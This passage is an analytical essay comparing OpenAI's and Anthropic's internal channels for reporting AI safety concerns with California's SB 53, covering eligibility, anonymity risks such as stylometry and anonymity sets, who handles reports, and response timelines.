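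That makes the loss of reportable breaches smaller than it looks, but I don't think it is trivial. To use the escape clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. If the company had lowered its safeguards without doing both, an employee could have reported it.

Weakening the RSP does not automatically narrow what SB 53 makes reportable, because Anthropic handles its duties under the Act in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. An Anthropic engineer who notices a missing test should check both the RSP and that framework.

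### Who may report

Both companies open their channels to more people than SB 53 requires, since the Act covers only employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, agents, the "extended workforce" and anyone else providing services to the company. It asks extended workers, who have a primary employer other than OpenAI, to report to that employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency.

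This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the request is in a footnote to the passage on Misconduct and does not seem to apply to AI Safety Concerns. In any case, a contractor who thinks OpenAI skipped a test is complaining about OpenAI employees. The request could still discourage a contractor who isn't sure who was responsible, particularly one whose employer wants to keep OpenAI as a client.

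OpenAI's general definition does not mention former staff, although the Right to Warn signatories had asked for a process open to them. An appendix extends the policy's protections to former employees, job applicants, board members and shareholders where EU law requires it. Someone who resigns in California over a safety decision could probably still file a report on the Integrity Line's website, but OpenAI has not promised to handle it under the policy.

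Anthropic's RSP promises a reporting process for "Anthropic staff" but not for former employees. AIWI found that the company's December 2025 reporting policy was written for employees and board members, but also seems to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate models. AIWI could not establish how far this coverage went, or whether it included the extended workforce.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may publish their concerns, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. They therefore need an internal channel less than contractors do.

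### Four concerns compared

The table assumes that the person reporting is eligible to use each channel. The Anthropic column covers only the RSP process, so some concerns outside that process may still be reportable under the company's unpublished policies.

| Concern | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's RSP process | SB 53 channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company skipped an evaluation that its framework requires | Yes, as an AI Safety Concern; as Misconduct if the breach was intentional or illegal | Yes, if the requirement is in the RSP itself | Yes, if the requirement is in the framework published under the Act |
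| The company rushed a launch but broke no rule | Yes, as an AI Safety Concern about the launch process | No | No, unless the launch creates a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
| The company made a misleading public claim about safety | Probably, as Misconduct if it broke a law or policy, or as an AI Safety Concern if it hides a risk of harm | Probably, if the claim is in a Risk Report; probably not if it is in an interview | Yes, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework and the Act prohibits it |
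| A model is likely to kill 30 people | Yes, as an AI Safety Concern | Only if the company also broke the RSP | Not as a catastrophic danger, because 30 deaths are below the Act's threshold; yes if the company also broke the Act |

A skipped evaluation may be harder to report under the current RSP than it seems. Version 3.4 requires Risk Reports to document evaluations of each model they cover, but Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will be needed. An employee could report that a Risk Report contained no evaluations of a model, or described one that never took place. It would be harder to report that the company had left out a test she considered essential.

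A complaint that a Risk Report is misleading is also less certain to count than it should be. Anthropic says it intends the reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", which is weaker than a promise. A false account of a test would probably be a breach, because the RSP requires the report to give the results. A report that was accurate in every detail but misleading overall would be harder to challenge.

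The danger of 30 deaths can fall outside both narrow channels. SB 53 excludes it because it is too small. The RSP process covers only noncompliance with the policy, so even a danger to 30 million people would fall outside it if Anthropic had complied.

### Narrow or broad?

A narrow scope lets staff and investigators check a claim against written rules, and makes it hard for the company to dismiss a proven breach as a difference of opinion. It should also keep out complaints that belong with human resources.

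But a channel limited to policy breaches can cover minor lapses and miss serious dangers. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A rushed launch could be far more dangerous without breaking any rule. A narrow scope also requires reporters to interpret the policy, and someone who is unsure whether a concern counts may not report it.

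OpenAI's broad scope covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, which is useful when the technology changes this quickly. Its weakness is that it groups very different concerns together. Informed people disagree about whether a model is too risky to release, and OpenAI reminds staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is a fair reply to someone who dislikes a launch decision, but a poor one to someone who has found that a test was missing.

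I think developers would do better to accept almost any safety concern but investigate every alleged breach of their safety frameworks as a breach. OpenAI's policy is already close to this. OpenAI would mainly need to investigate noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework even when it was unintentional and legal, instead of treating those cases as matters for discussion. An investigator can find out whether the company ran a test without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

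## How an anonymous report is made and how its author can still be identified

An anonymous report usually goes through a website that an outside vendor runs for the developer. The vendor can keep the reporter's name and IP address from her employer, but on a small team the information in her report may be enough to identify her.

### Filing a report

In 2024, when Anthropic's reporting policy was still private, one of its employees publicly described how the anonymous channel worked. The employee had forgotten what the internal link was called and had to search a list of company shortcuts for it. The link opened a two-page policy that linked to a third-party reporting platform. Anyone could open this second link, so staff could report from a personal device or after leaving the company. The platform had a form for describing the concern and attaching documents. It then gave the reporter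 a random password for logging in later to add information or exchange messages.

The procedure seems similar today, but both companies' policies are now public, so staff no longer have to search company systems to find the rules. Anthropic posted a revised version of its policy in March 2026, a month after releasing it internally. The engineer with the missing test can read either policy at home, which is worth doing because a company may log what staff look up on its internal sites.

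Anthropic's platform comes from NAVEX, a US compliance-software company, according to AIWI. OpenAI's policy does not name a vendor, but its Integrity Line link leads to a domain that belongs to EQS, a Munich company whose reporting product is also called Integrity Line.

After filing, the engineer has to return to the website, or call, to read her employer's questions and answer them. NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions*, which covers its EthicsPoint product, explains that each reporter receives a random "report key" and chooses a password for this purpose. If she loses either one, she has to file a new report that mentions the old one. NAVEX could only send her a new password if it knew how to reach her.

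Some employers, such as EY, an accounting firm that also uses NAVEX, let reporters leave a personal email address to be notified of new messages. NAVEX holds the address and does not include it in the report to EY. The reporter no longer has to keep checking the site, but NAVEX then has a record that links her to the report.

Reporters can also report by telephone. At NAVEX, an interviewer types the caller's answers into the same web form, and OpenAI accepts oral reports through the Integrity Line. Writing is probably safer, because a colleague who heard a recording might recognize the reporter's voice.

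Evidence is harder to submit safely because the safest device for filing is one the employer does not control, but the documents are on the employer's systems. OpenAI lists taking documents outside its IT system as an example of misconduct, unless the law protects it. An engineer who emails herself a file to attach at home may break a rule and will probably leave a record of the transfer. She would do better to give the document's name and location and let the investigator retrieve it.

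### What the companies and their vendors promise

Anthropic tells staff that it cannot unmask people who report anonymously on the platform, and that it guarantees anonymity only there. An employee who first asks about a matter informally in person, or emails an executive about it, has no such guarantee. If she later reports the same matter anonymously, her earlier contact will suggest that she wrote the report.

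OpenAI tells anonymous users of its Integrity Line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata is information about a message other than its content, such as the sender's internet address or the time of sending. An investigator who wants more information or a meeting asks through the line, and the reporter can decline.

Both promises describe what the employer can do. The vendor could still hold identifying data, so a reporter's anonymity also depends on the vendor's practices. A website has to receive a visitor's internet (IP) address to send a page back, so the vendor can promise only to discard the address or never to record it.

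EQS makes the stronger claims. *Whistleblowing Software for Secure Reporting and Case Management* states that the company logs no IP addresses, collects no metadata and does no device fingerprinting, which is recognizing a device by its combination of settings. On its security page, EQS adds that encryption prevents it from ever accessing a client's reports. It also advertises AI tools that transcribe, summarize and sort reports, and these need readable text. EQS does not explain how the tools fit with its encryption claim, though the two may be compatible if the processing happens under the client's control.

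The accounting firm PwC audits the EQS platform every year under the ISAE 3000 standard and tests whether its controls worked over a period of time. EQS calls its privacy protections "independently verifiable". That is close to the "verifiably anonymous process" that the Right to Warn signatories wanted, but an auditor does the verifying, and the reporter, who sees only a web page, has to trust the audit.

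NAVEX's documents are harder to reconcile. The company says in its answers about EthicsPoint that it keeps no internal connection logs with IP addresses. The part of its *Privacy Statement* that covers its applications, updated in September 2025, says that IP addresses "may be automatically collected" to protect its systems. Both could be true, because the statement also covers software for staff training and policy management, and it does not list IP addresses among the data that EthicsPoint may collect. NAVEX also sells a second reporting product, WhistleB, and AIWI does not specify which one Anthropic uses.

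According to the same statement, NAVEX's customers decide what personal information it collects and how long it keeps it, and NAVEX follows their instructions unless the law prohibits that. On a reporting line, the customer is the employer. NAVEX may also disclose information in response to a subpoena or in connection with an investigation of suspected illegal activity. Whether Anthropic is right that it cannot unmask anyone therefore probably depends on its settings and its contract with NAVEX. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has asked for identifying data, but outsiders can't inspect the contract, the settings or the server logs.

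An employer may be able to identify a reporter without the vendor's metadata. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to manage staff devices centrally, log activity on them in detail, collect security logs in one place and set up an insider threat program. These are sensible measures against the theft of model weights, but a managed laptop could also record that someone opened the reporting site twenty minutes before a report arrived, and the company could use that record to identify the reporter.

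NAVEX suggests that anyone uneasy about using a work computer use one outside the workplace. It says many people do this, since fewer than 12% of reports arrive during business hours, but that is weak evidence because people take work laptops home. The engineer should use her own device and internet connection, since the office network may also keep logs.

### Who could have written the report

In research on anonymous communication, a message's anonymity set is everyone who could have sent it. *Waterfiling* (2016), a paper on the anonymity network Tor, uses Pfitzmann and Hansen's definition, under which a person is anonymous if nobody can identify her within that set. A report's anonymity set is everyone who could have written it, and each fact in the report can shrink that set.

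Suppose the engineer discovers that her team did run the missing test, that the model did badly, and that a manager decided at a meeting to leave out the result. Sixty people work on the project, nine of them saw the result, and four, including the engineer, were at the meeting. If nobody has told anyone else, and everyone in each group is equally likely to have written the report, the probabilities are as follows.

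| Most revealing fact in the report | People who could have written it | Probability for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company published no result for a test it had promised | 60 | 1/60, or about 2% |
| The model did badly on the test | 9 | 1/9, or about 11% |
| What the manager said at the meeting | 4 | 1/4, or 25% |

People in the set are rarely equally likely to have filed the report. Suppose the engineer objected at the meeting, and the manager thinks she is five times as likely to have filed it as each of the other three. The weights 5, 1, 1 and 1 add up to 8, so her probability is 5/8, or about 63%, and each colleague's is 1/8.

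Most whistleblowers raise a concern informally before they try an official channel. If they later report it anonymously, the people who heard the concern can often easily guess who wrote the report.

The manager would still be wrong three times in eight. Weak anonymity therefore also puts people who never use the channel at risk. If the engineer had objected and then let the matter drop, she might take the blame for a report that a quieter colleague wrote.

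*A Combinatorial Enumeration Approach for Measuring Anonymity* (2009) describes several ways to measure anonymity from such a distribution. Reiter and Rubin give each person a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the person is the sender, so the engineer, at 5/8, scores 3/8 and each colleague, at 1/8, scores 7/8. Serjantov and Danezis summarize the uncertainty of the whole set in one number, its entropy, S = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. Four equally likely people give 2 bits. The engineer and her colleagues give about 1.55 bits, the same as about 2.9 equally likely people.

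Entropy can be badly misleading about one person's safety. *Waterfiling* gives an example with 1,025 possible senders, one with a probability of 1/2 and the others with 1/2048 each. The entropy is 6 bits, slightly more than for 60 equally likely people, so by this measure the person with a probability of 1/2 is in a safer group than someone who is one of those 60. The engineer's safety depends on the probability assigned to her, so it doesn't tell her much if her company points out that hundreds of people can use its channel.

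The Anthropic employee who described the channel in 2024 thought that if only one person could have written a report, the company could do little beyond its commitments not to retaliate.

### What else narrows the set

Restricting access to the channel can make reporters easier to identify. SB 53 lets a developer limit the channel to covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will probably be able to identify internal reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. If only two of the four people at the meeting are covered employees, and the engineer is one of them, the probability that she wrote the report rises from 5/8 to 5/6. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not limit its anonymous channel to covered employees. Open access helps only when people outside the covered group also know the facts,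 so it would not help the engineer if all four were covered employees.

Writing style can also help identify a report's author. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) names whistleblowing as a case where this threat is evident, and notes that people leave a lasting record of their writing in places such as their employer's computers. An AI developer can use some of the best language models to compare a report with years of its staff's messages and documents.

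Language models are fairly good at identifying anonymous authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether a reader who already suspected a few people could identify the author of an anonymous scientific paper. Choosing among experts in closely related fields, human researchers named the right author 11% of the time and language models 42%. A safety report would also point to a small group of specialists. But a scientific paper may reveal more about its author than a short complaint does, so the 42% figure may not apply to reports.

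Even weak evidence of this kind strengthens the manager's suspicion. If the engineer is twice as likely as any of the others to write in the report's style, the weights become 10, 1, 1 and 1, and her probability that the engineer wrote it rises from 63% to 77%.

The engineer can make her writing style harder to recognize by having a language model rewrite the report. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) built a short profile of each writer's style and had a model rewrite the text to suppress that style. On blogs and reviews, this cut the score of authorship-attribution systems by 60–70% and kept the meaning. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an AI agent explained which features gave the author away, and rewriting guided by that explanation also made the author harder to identify. The engineer should not do this with her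 employer's model on a work account, since the company may keep a copy of the conversation.

Rewriting a report changes its style but must preserve its facts for the report to be useful. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that common methods for removing personal details from text can leave enough meaning to re-identify people. This is a reason for caution about EQS's automatic anonymization of reports, since a description of a meeting can still identify the people who attended after their names are deleted.

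Under SB 53, reports are shared with officers and directors each quarter, which adds readers who can recognize those facts. A compliance officer might not know who was at the meeting, while the executive in charge of the project might know at once. The Act's exception for accused executives does not solve this, because an executive can recognize the author of a report that does not accuse them. The engineer should therefore assume that the head of her project will read the full report.

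### How much detail to give

NAVEX warns reporters not to identify themselves by accident with phrases such as "From my cube next to Jan Smith…" or "In my 33 years…". Those phrases are easy to delete, but other details that could identify the engineer are harder to leave out because they are often what makes her report worth investigating. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a misconduct report that is too vague.

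Anthropic asks reporters to leave out sensitive technical details. This makes sense for a form hosted on another company's servers, and it may also make the reporter harder to identify, because only a few people know such details. But an investigator may need those details to find the right model or test.

The engineer can reduce the risk of being identified by reporting facts that many people know. She could leave out the meeting and write that the company promised a particular test in its safety framework but published no result for it. Any of the 60 people on the project could have noticed that, and an investigator can check it against the company's records without knowing who complained.

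That weakens the report, because the meeting is the best evidence that the manager left the result out on purpose. Without evidence of intent, OpenAI might only review the omission as an AI Safety Concern instead of formally investigating it.

The two-way mailbox partly helps because it lets her disclose information gradually. She can start with the missing result and see whether the investigator finds the rest. If the company seems to be reaching the wrong explanation, she can decide whether to mention the meeting. But each answer can further narrow the set of possible authors, and she can't safely answer some reasonable questions, such as how she knows what the manager said. If she refuses to answer, the investigation may stall.

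The reporter faces a similar choice about when to report. A report that arrives the evening after the meeting suggests that someone who was there wrote it. Waiting a few weeks gives the news time to spread, so more people could have written the report. That delay is reasonable for a lapse in paperwork, but not if the company is about to release a dangerous model.

### Legal limits on identifying a reporter

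SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company to try to find out who wrote a report, as the Institute for Law & AI confirms. Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a process through which a covered employee "may anonymously disclose information" but does not address anonymity further.

An employee could argue that the word "anonymously" implies that a company may not try to identify people who use its channel. A company that routinely does so arguably isn't providing an anonymous process, let alone a reasonable one. The company would reply that it let people leave out their names, as the Act requires. The employee has some support in the section's rules on temporary injunctions, under which a court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. But she would first have to persuade the court that trying to identify people violated the section, and no provision clearly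 says so.

A company's own rules can prohibit attempts to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI's October 2024 policy prohibited its personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The January 2026 version replaces that sentence with the promise about metadata and a commitment to respect requests for anonymity from people who raise AI safety concerns.

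The new promise is a poor substitute for the old rule. A manager could identify a report's author without metadata by asking around about who was upset after a meeting, which the 2024 policy prohibited. The ban may survive in an internal document, and OpenAI could perhaps treat such questioning as retaliation, which it defines to include adverse action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Still, restoring the sentence that banned it would be easy and would address a means of identification that technology can't prevent.

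OpenAI promises more to people in EU member states where it has 50 or more employees. In an appendix for those states, it says it will not disclose a reporter's identity beyond "authorized personnel" without her explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure. Where the law allows, it will warn her first. The rule also covers information from which someone could deduce her identity "directly or indirectly", wording that closely follows the EU's Whistleblower Directive, so it can apply to the content of a report as well as the name on it. If the engineer worked in Dublin, OpenAI would need her consent before showing the project's managers a passage about the four-person meeting, unless those managers were authorized to handle the report.

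AIWI criticizes OpenAI for putting the consent rule only in the EU appendix, which leaves staff elsewhere unsure whether they have similar protection. In the policy's California terms, OpenAI promises only that it will share information with a limited number of people who need to know it, and the company decides who they are. Under the Korean clause, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment. Under the United Arab Emirates clause, it may have to reveal a reporter's identity to the authorities during an official investigation.

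Extending the EU rule to California would help, but it probably would not prevent the quarterly circulation to officers and directors, because SB 53 requires that circulation and the rule makes an exception for disclosures required by law.

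## Who receives a report and what they do with it

At Anthropic, a report about the missing test goes by default to the executive who approves models for release. That executive could stop the release but may already have approved it. At OpenAI, the report goes to the Compliance team, which relies on other people to judge questions of AI safety. Compliance probably had no part in the release decision, but it has no stated power to reverse one.

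### From a report to Anthropic's board

Under the noncompliance policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, its Integrity and Compliance team manages each case. The team passes the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), or to another senior leader if the reporter names one. Because the team knows about each report, the RSO could not easily ignore one unnoticed.

In version 3.4 of its RSP, current as of December 2026, Anthropic commits to "promptly investigate" reports, correct any breach it confirms, and document each report and its findings. This is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about most safety concerns, although "promptly" could mean a week or a quarter.

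Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on reports of noncompliance, including those the company could not substantiate. That is sensible, since an executive could otherwise keep a complaint from the directors by deciding it was unfounded. The board should hear sooner if the company finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk. In that case the company may also tell the public.

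Both conditions for early notice depend on the result of the investigation, so until it ends, the board may not hear of even a very serious allegation before the next quarterly update. Suppose the engineer files her report two weeks before the model's release and the investigation takes ten weeks. If the board gets an update every 13 weeks, the chance that one falls in those two weeks is 2/13, or about 15%. The RSO could tell the directors earlier, but the RSP does not require it.

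When AIWI described the process in December 2025, the RSO was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. Kaplan had taken over the role in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. The RSP gives the RSO several other duties:

- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models;
- checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
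- proposing changes to the policy and deciding what it means in unclear cases.

The RSO and the chief executive also give final approval to each Risk Report. If the engineer complains that a Risk Report describes a test that never took place, the complaint goes by default to one of the two people who approved it. If it is unclear whether the RSP required the test, the RSO decides that too. A conscientious RSO might still investigate well and would know whom to ask, but upholding the complaint would mean concluding that the RSO had missed something.

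In the December 2025 version of Anthropic's noncompliance policy, reports went to the RSO, and reports about the RSO's behavior went to the company's president. The February revision gave staff more ways to report, including by email. It also introduced informal inquiries, which do not start an investigation.

That could mislead an employee. She might ask an executive about the missing results, get a friendly reply, and assume the company is looking into it, when nobody has to investigate or tell the board. If she wants an investigation, she should write that she is making a report.

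The choice of recipients is probably the bigger improvement. Anthropic now promises that the options will include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, so a reporter who distrusts the RSO does not have to choose one of the RSO's subordinates. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member.

An executive with a board seat would satisfy that last rule, because the board member does not have to be independent of management. The phrase "at least one recipient" also leaves open who the others are, and the RSP does not expressly prevent a report from going to an RSO accused in it. Connecticut's law is stricter on this point.

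The RSP has no special rule for a report about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports alongside the RSO. The reporter could choose a different executive to receive the report, but that executive presumably works for the chief executive. Sending such reports to an independent director would be an easy fix.

In the RSP, Anthropic promises quarterly updates on noncompliance only to its board, not to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to provide outside oversight. The company regularly briefs the trust on its Risk Reports and must arrange an external review of one if the trust asks. But an employee who thinks the board itself has tolerated a breach has no stated route to the trust.

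The one outside check on the process is a third-party review, which Anthropic commissions about once a year, of whether it followed the RSP's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could presumably check whether someone investigated each report and whether the board got its updates. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that an investigation took place without assessing whether its conclusion was correct.

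### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and brings in experts when it needs them. Staff can also tell a manager, and OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on promptly. The Legal team was more central under OpenAI's 2024 policy, when it had its own email address for concerns and answered questions about the policy. In January 2026, OpenAI named Legal as one of four teams that handle reports of potential violations.

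What happens next depends on whether the company treats the report as Misconduct or as an AI Safety Concern. For Misconduct, OpenAI describes seven stages:

1. **Acknowledge.** The company aims to confirm that it has received the report within two business days.
2. **Assign.** After checking for conflicts of interest, it sends the report to the right team. If the allegation is credible, this is typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal.
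3. **Fact-finding.** The investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. **Analyze.** The investigator or the appropriate team tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a policy.
5. **Align.** The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as HR, and then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
6. **Close.** OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, it gives an update within 30 days of the report.
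7. **Check.** For some kinds of concern, including retaliation and harassment, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

The 30-day limit applies to the update, and OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. That is reasonable, because a complicated case can take longer than a month and a rushed investigator is likely to miss things. But an investigation of a skipped test could easily still be open after the launch it concerns.

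Agreeing on the outcome with a manager seems riskier. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case, but mentions no second check when the investigator brings the findings to a manager. If the engineer's own manager dropped the test, the appropriate manager is presumably someone more senior, who may have been pressing for the launch date. The investigator can still find that a breach occurred, but someone with an interest in the launch could influence what the company does about it.

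In Misconduct cases, OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. This is better than Anthropic's rule in one respect, because directors can hear of an allegation before anyone has confirmed it. But the wording is weaker than that of OpenAI's 2024 policy, which described a process for sending certain categories of concern directly to the committee.

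OpenAI's Misconduct procedure also mentions only the board's Audit Committee, which is odd because the board has a Safety and Security Committee that the company lists as a possible destination for AI Safety Concerns. Read literally, the procedures might send an accidental breach of a safety policy to the safety committee but a deliberate one to the Audit Committee. OpenAI may well involve both committees in practice.

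For an AI Safety Concern, there are no numbered stages and no dates. The Compliance team reviews the concern with subject matter experts. They may conclude that it is about a business or policy decision that the company made, or is making, with the appropriate people involved. Otherwise they may escalate it to one of three places:

- senior leadership;
- the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body whose recommendations inform OpenAI's judgment that a model's remaining risks are acceptable;
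- the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review has ended. OpenAI adds that the process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature".

### Why OpenAI reviews safety concerns instead of investigating them

OpenAI says it aims to find out whether the right people are making, or have made, a safety decision with enough information. The company argues that safety concerns often take a lot of context to evaluate, that colleagues can disagree about them in good faith, and that ordinary discussion is usually the best way to settle them. The Integrity Line is therefore an additional way to get information to the decision-makers.

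If a researcher thinks a model is too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release, a compliance officer cannot settle the question by interviewing witnesses. But the officer can find out whether the people who approved the release had seen the researcher's evidence, and can send it to them if they hadn't. Investigating a technical disagreement also turns it into an accusation against someone, which could make colleagues defensive about a risk they might otherwise have discussed openly.

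Checking only whether the right people made a decision with all the information works badly when the complaint is that the company broke a rule. Suppose an engineer reports that a release went ahead without a test the company had promised in its Preparedness Framework. If the executives who approved the release knew the test was missing but put the launch date first, Compliance could close the review even though the engineer was correct and the company had broken its own framework.

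The same facts show that the breach was intentional, which makes it Misconduct under OpenAI's definition. A discovery that could end the review should therefore also trigger a formal investigation. OpenAI does not describe how a case moves from a review to an investigation. A competent compliance officer would probably notice the problem, but the policy would be safer if it required Compliance to open an investigation whenever a review reveals a knowing breach.

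Even so, the review is better than the 2024 procedure, which let OpenAI send an objection to a launch straight back to its planners. Compliance now has to look at the objection and can escalate it above the people planning the launch.

### What a reporter can expect in the first 90 days

The table follows an anonymous report filed on a Monday (day 0). The SB 53 column applies if the reporter is a covered employee and the Act covers her concern. "Gap" means nothing is due to her on that date. The Anthropic column covers the commitments in the RSP itself.

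| Day | OpenAI: Misconduct | OpenAI: AI Safety Concern | Anthropic's RSP | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Acknowledgement, as a target | Gap | Gap; the company must investigate "promptly" | Gap |
| 30 | Update, barring extenuating circumstances | Gap | Gap | First monthly update |
| 60 | Gap, unless the case closes | Gap | Gap | Second monthly update |
| 60–75 | Possible check-in if the case closed on day 30, for concerns such as retaliation | Gap | Gap | Gap |
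| 90 | Gap, unless the case closes | Gap | Gap for the reporter; the board should have had a quarterly update | Third monthly update; officers and directors should have seen the report |
| When the case ends | Notice that OpenAI has resolved the issue | Notice that the review has ended | No notice to the reporter specified | No separate notice specified |

Without SB 53, someone who raised an AI Safety Concern at OpenAI could wait 90 days without the company missing a deadline. The Act requires monthly updates even if a company's policy does not mention them, so a covered employee with a qualifying report is entitled to more than OpenAI's policy promises. But the employee may not know this, and the Act does not give colleagues outside the covered group the same right.

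Quarterly updates to the board can be almost six months apart. If they come at regular intervals, a report waits at most about three months and on average about six weeks. But updates on 2 January and 30 June would fall in consecutive quarters, and a report filed on 3 January would wait 178 days. A company could avoid this by sending each update within a fixed number of days after the quarter ends.

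None of these timetables depends on a model's release date. If the engineer files her report ten days before the launch, OpenAI may acknowledge it before the model is public, but neither company promises her an answer by then. She should put the launch date in the first line of her report, because an investigator who doesn't know about it has no reason to hurry.

An expedited procedure would help. For example, a company could promise that someone with the power to delay a release will read any report about a missing safety test within one business day, and record a reason if the release goes ahead. This would make it harder for an executive to claim afterwards that the report had arrived too late to consider, without giving every employee a veto.

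### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

AIWI evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU directive and Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who convened the group that developed the international standard for such systems. AIWI identified seven priority problems that it thought would probably deter well-informed insiders from using the channel. The table compares each one with the January 2026 policy.

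| AIWI's criticism of the 2024 policy | OpenAI's 2026 revision | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Legal team controlled the process | Compliance now coordinates it | Compliance may not be independent of Legal, HR and executives |
| There was no independent governance | A safety concern can reach the board's Safety and Security Committee | Compliance has discretion over whether it does |
| Nobody monitored the system or reported on it publicly | No change | The whole problem |
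| The company promised reporters no communication | Two dates for Misconduct, and a notice when a safety review ends | No dates for safety reviews |
| It was unclear whether staff could enforce the protections | No binding language | The whole problem |
| The scope and the recipients were confusing | A separate category and procedure for AI Safety Concerns | A skipped test can still fall into either category |
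| There was no framework for protecting confidentiality | A consent rule in the EU appendix | No equivalent rule elsewhere |

AIWI found that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. Those three were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new commitments on communication. AIWI shared its findings with OpenAI before publishing them, but OpenAI said a revision was already under way, so it is hard to know how much the criticism influenced it.

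The count of eight is probably a little high, because it combines recommendations that OpenAI largely followed with others it followed only in part. AIWI also credits OpenAI with the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update without mentioning that both are in the Misconduct procedure. For safety concerns, which are AIWI's main interest, OpenAI has improved the routing much more than the communication.

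Of the remaining problems, the lack of an appeal may matter most to the engineer. If Compliance closes her case after talking to the wrong expert, OpenAI gives her no stated way to ask the Safety and Security Committee to review it. She could file a second report on the Integrity Line, but it would go back to Compliance. At Anthropic, she could try a different recipient, although the RSP does not mention appeals either.

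OpenAI reasonably warns that it will not resolve every concern to the reporter's satisfaction, but it could allow appeals without giving every unhappy employee a board hearing. It could limit appeals to claims that the reviewer misunderstood the facts or had a conflict of interest. An independent director could reject most of these after reading two pages, and would occasionally find a report that Compliance should not have closed.

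Compliance's independence is harder to judge from outside. In the appendix for EU staff, OpenAI designates Compliance as the "impartial function" that oversees reports, as the directive requires. It does not say who can hire or dismiss the head of Compliance, or whether that person can go to the board without an executive's permission. If the head of Compliance answers to the company's top lawyer, the move away from Legal may have changed less than it seems.

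AIWI also compared OpenAI's new policy with SB 53 and found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. SB 53 requires the first three, though OpenAI may do them without mentioning them in this policy. AIWI overstates the fourth, which would be a good idea but isn't required. SB 53 only excuses a company from showing a report to an officer or director accused in it.

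According to AIWI, Anthropic's December 2025 policy committed the company to verify compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". OpenAI's policy has no comparable commitment. AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure, but the commitment still gives Anthropic's staff a basis for asking about the results.

### Who should receive a report?

The main argument for sending reports to a technical executive is speed. An RSO who reads that a model has no result for a promised test can understand the problem in a minute, check with the evaluation team the same day, and withhold approval until the test is done. A compliance officer might need a week just to learn whether a substitute test was good enough.

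The executive's closeness to the work can also bias their judgment. The RSO may have approved the substitute test, or may have to explain a delay to the chief executive. This can affect the outcome even when the RSO acts in good faith. Someone who has already decided that a risk was acceptable will tend to see a complaint about it as a misunderstanding. Because they will often be right, they can easily miss a complaint that is correct.

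Company lawyers know what the law requires, including whether the company must report an incident to the state, and they usually did not build the model. But their client is the company. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group quoted by AIWI, warns that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint on to the government. The center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department.

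That advice seems too broad for the engineer's case. A lawyer acting in the company's interest may well want a missing test run before the release, since running it is cheaper than breaking the law. But once the model is public, the engineer wants the company to admit that it skipped the test, while a lawyer may want to limit what the company puts in writing. AIWI is also concerned that OpenAI could claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which might keep those discussions out of a later court case.

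Independent directors can overrule executives and have less personal stake in a particular launch, but they meet only periodically and depend on the company's staff for information. A director told that a test was missing would have to check the claim with someone, most obviously the executive responsible for testing. Unless the board has its own adviser or hires an investigator, the report may end up with the people it was meant to bypass.

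An outside body is the most independent recipient, and the Right to Warn signatories wanted one among the options. Its main difficulty is getting access to company information. Anthropic's plans for external review of its Risk Reports suggest how a company might handle this. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive the Risk Report redacted only as needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions.

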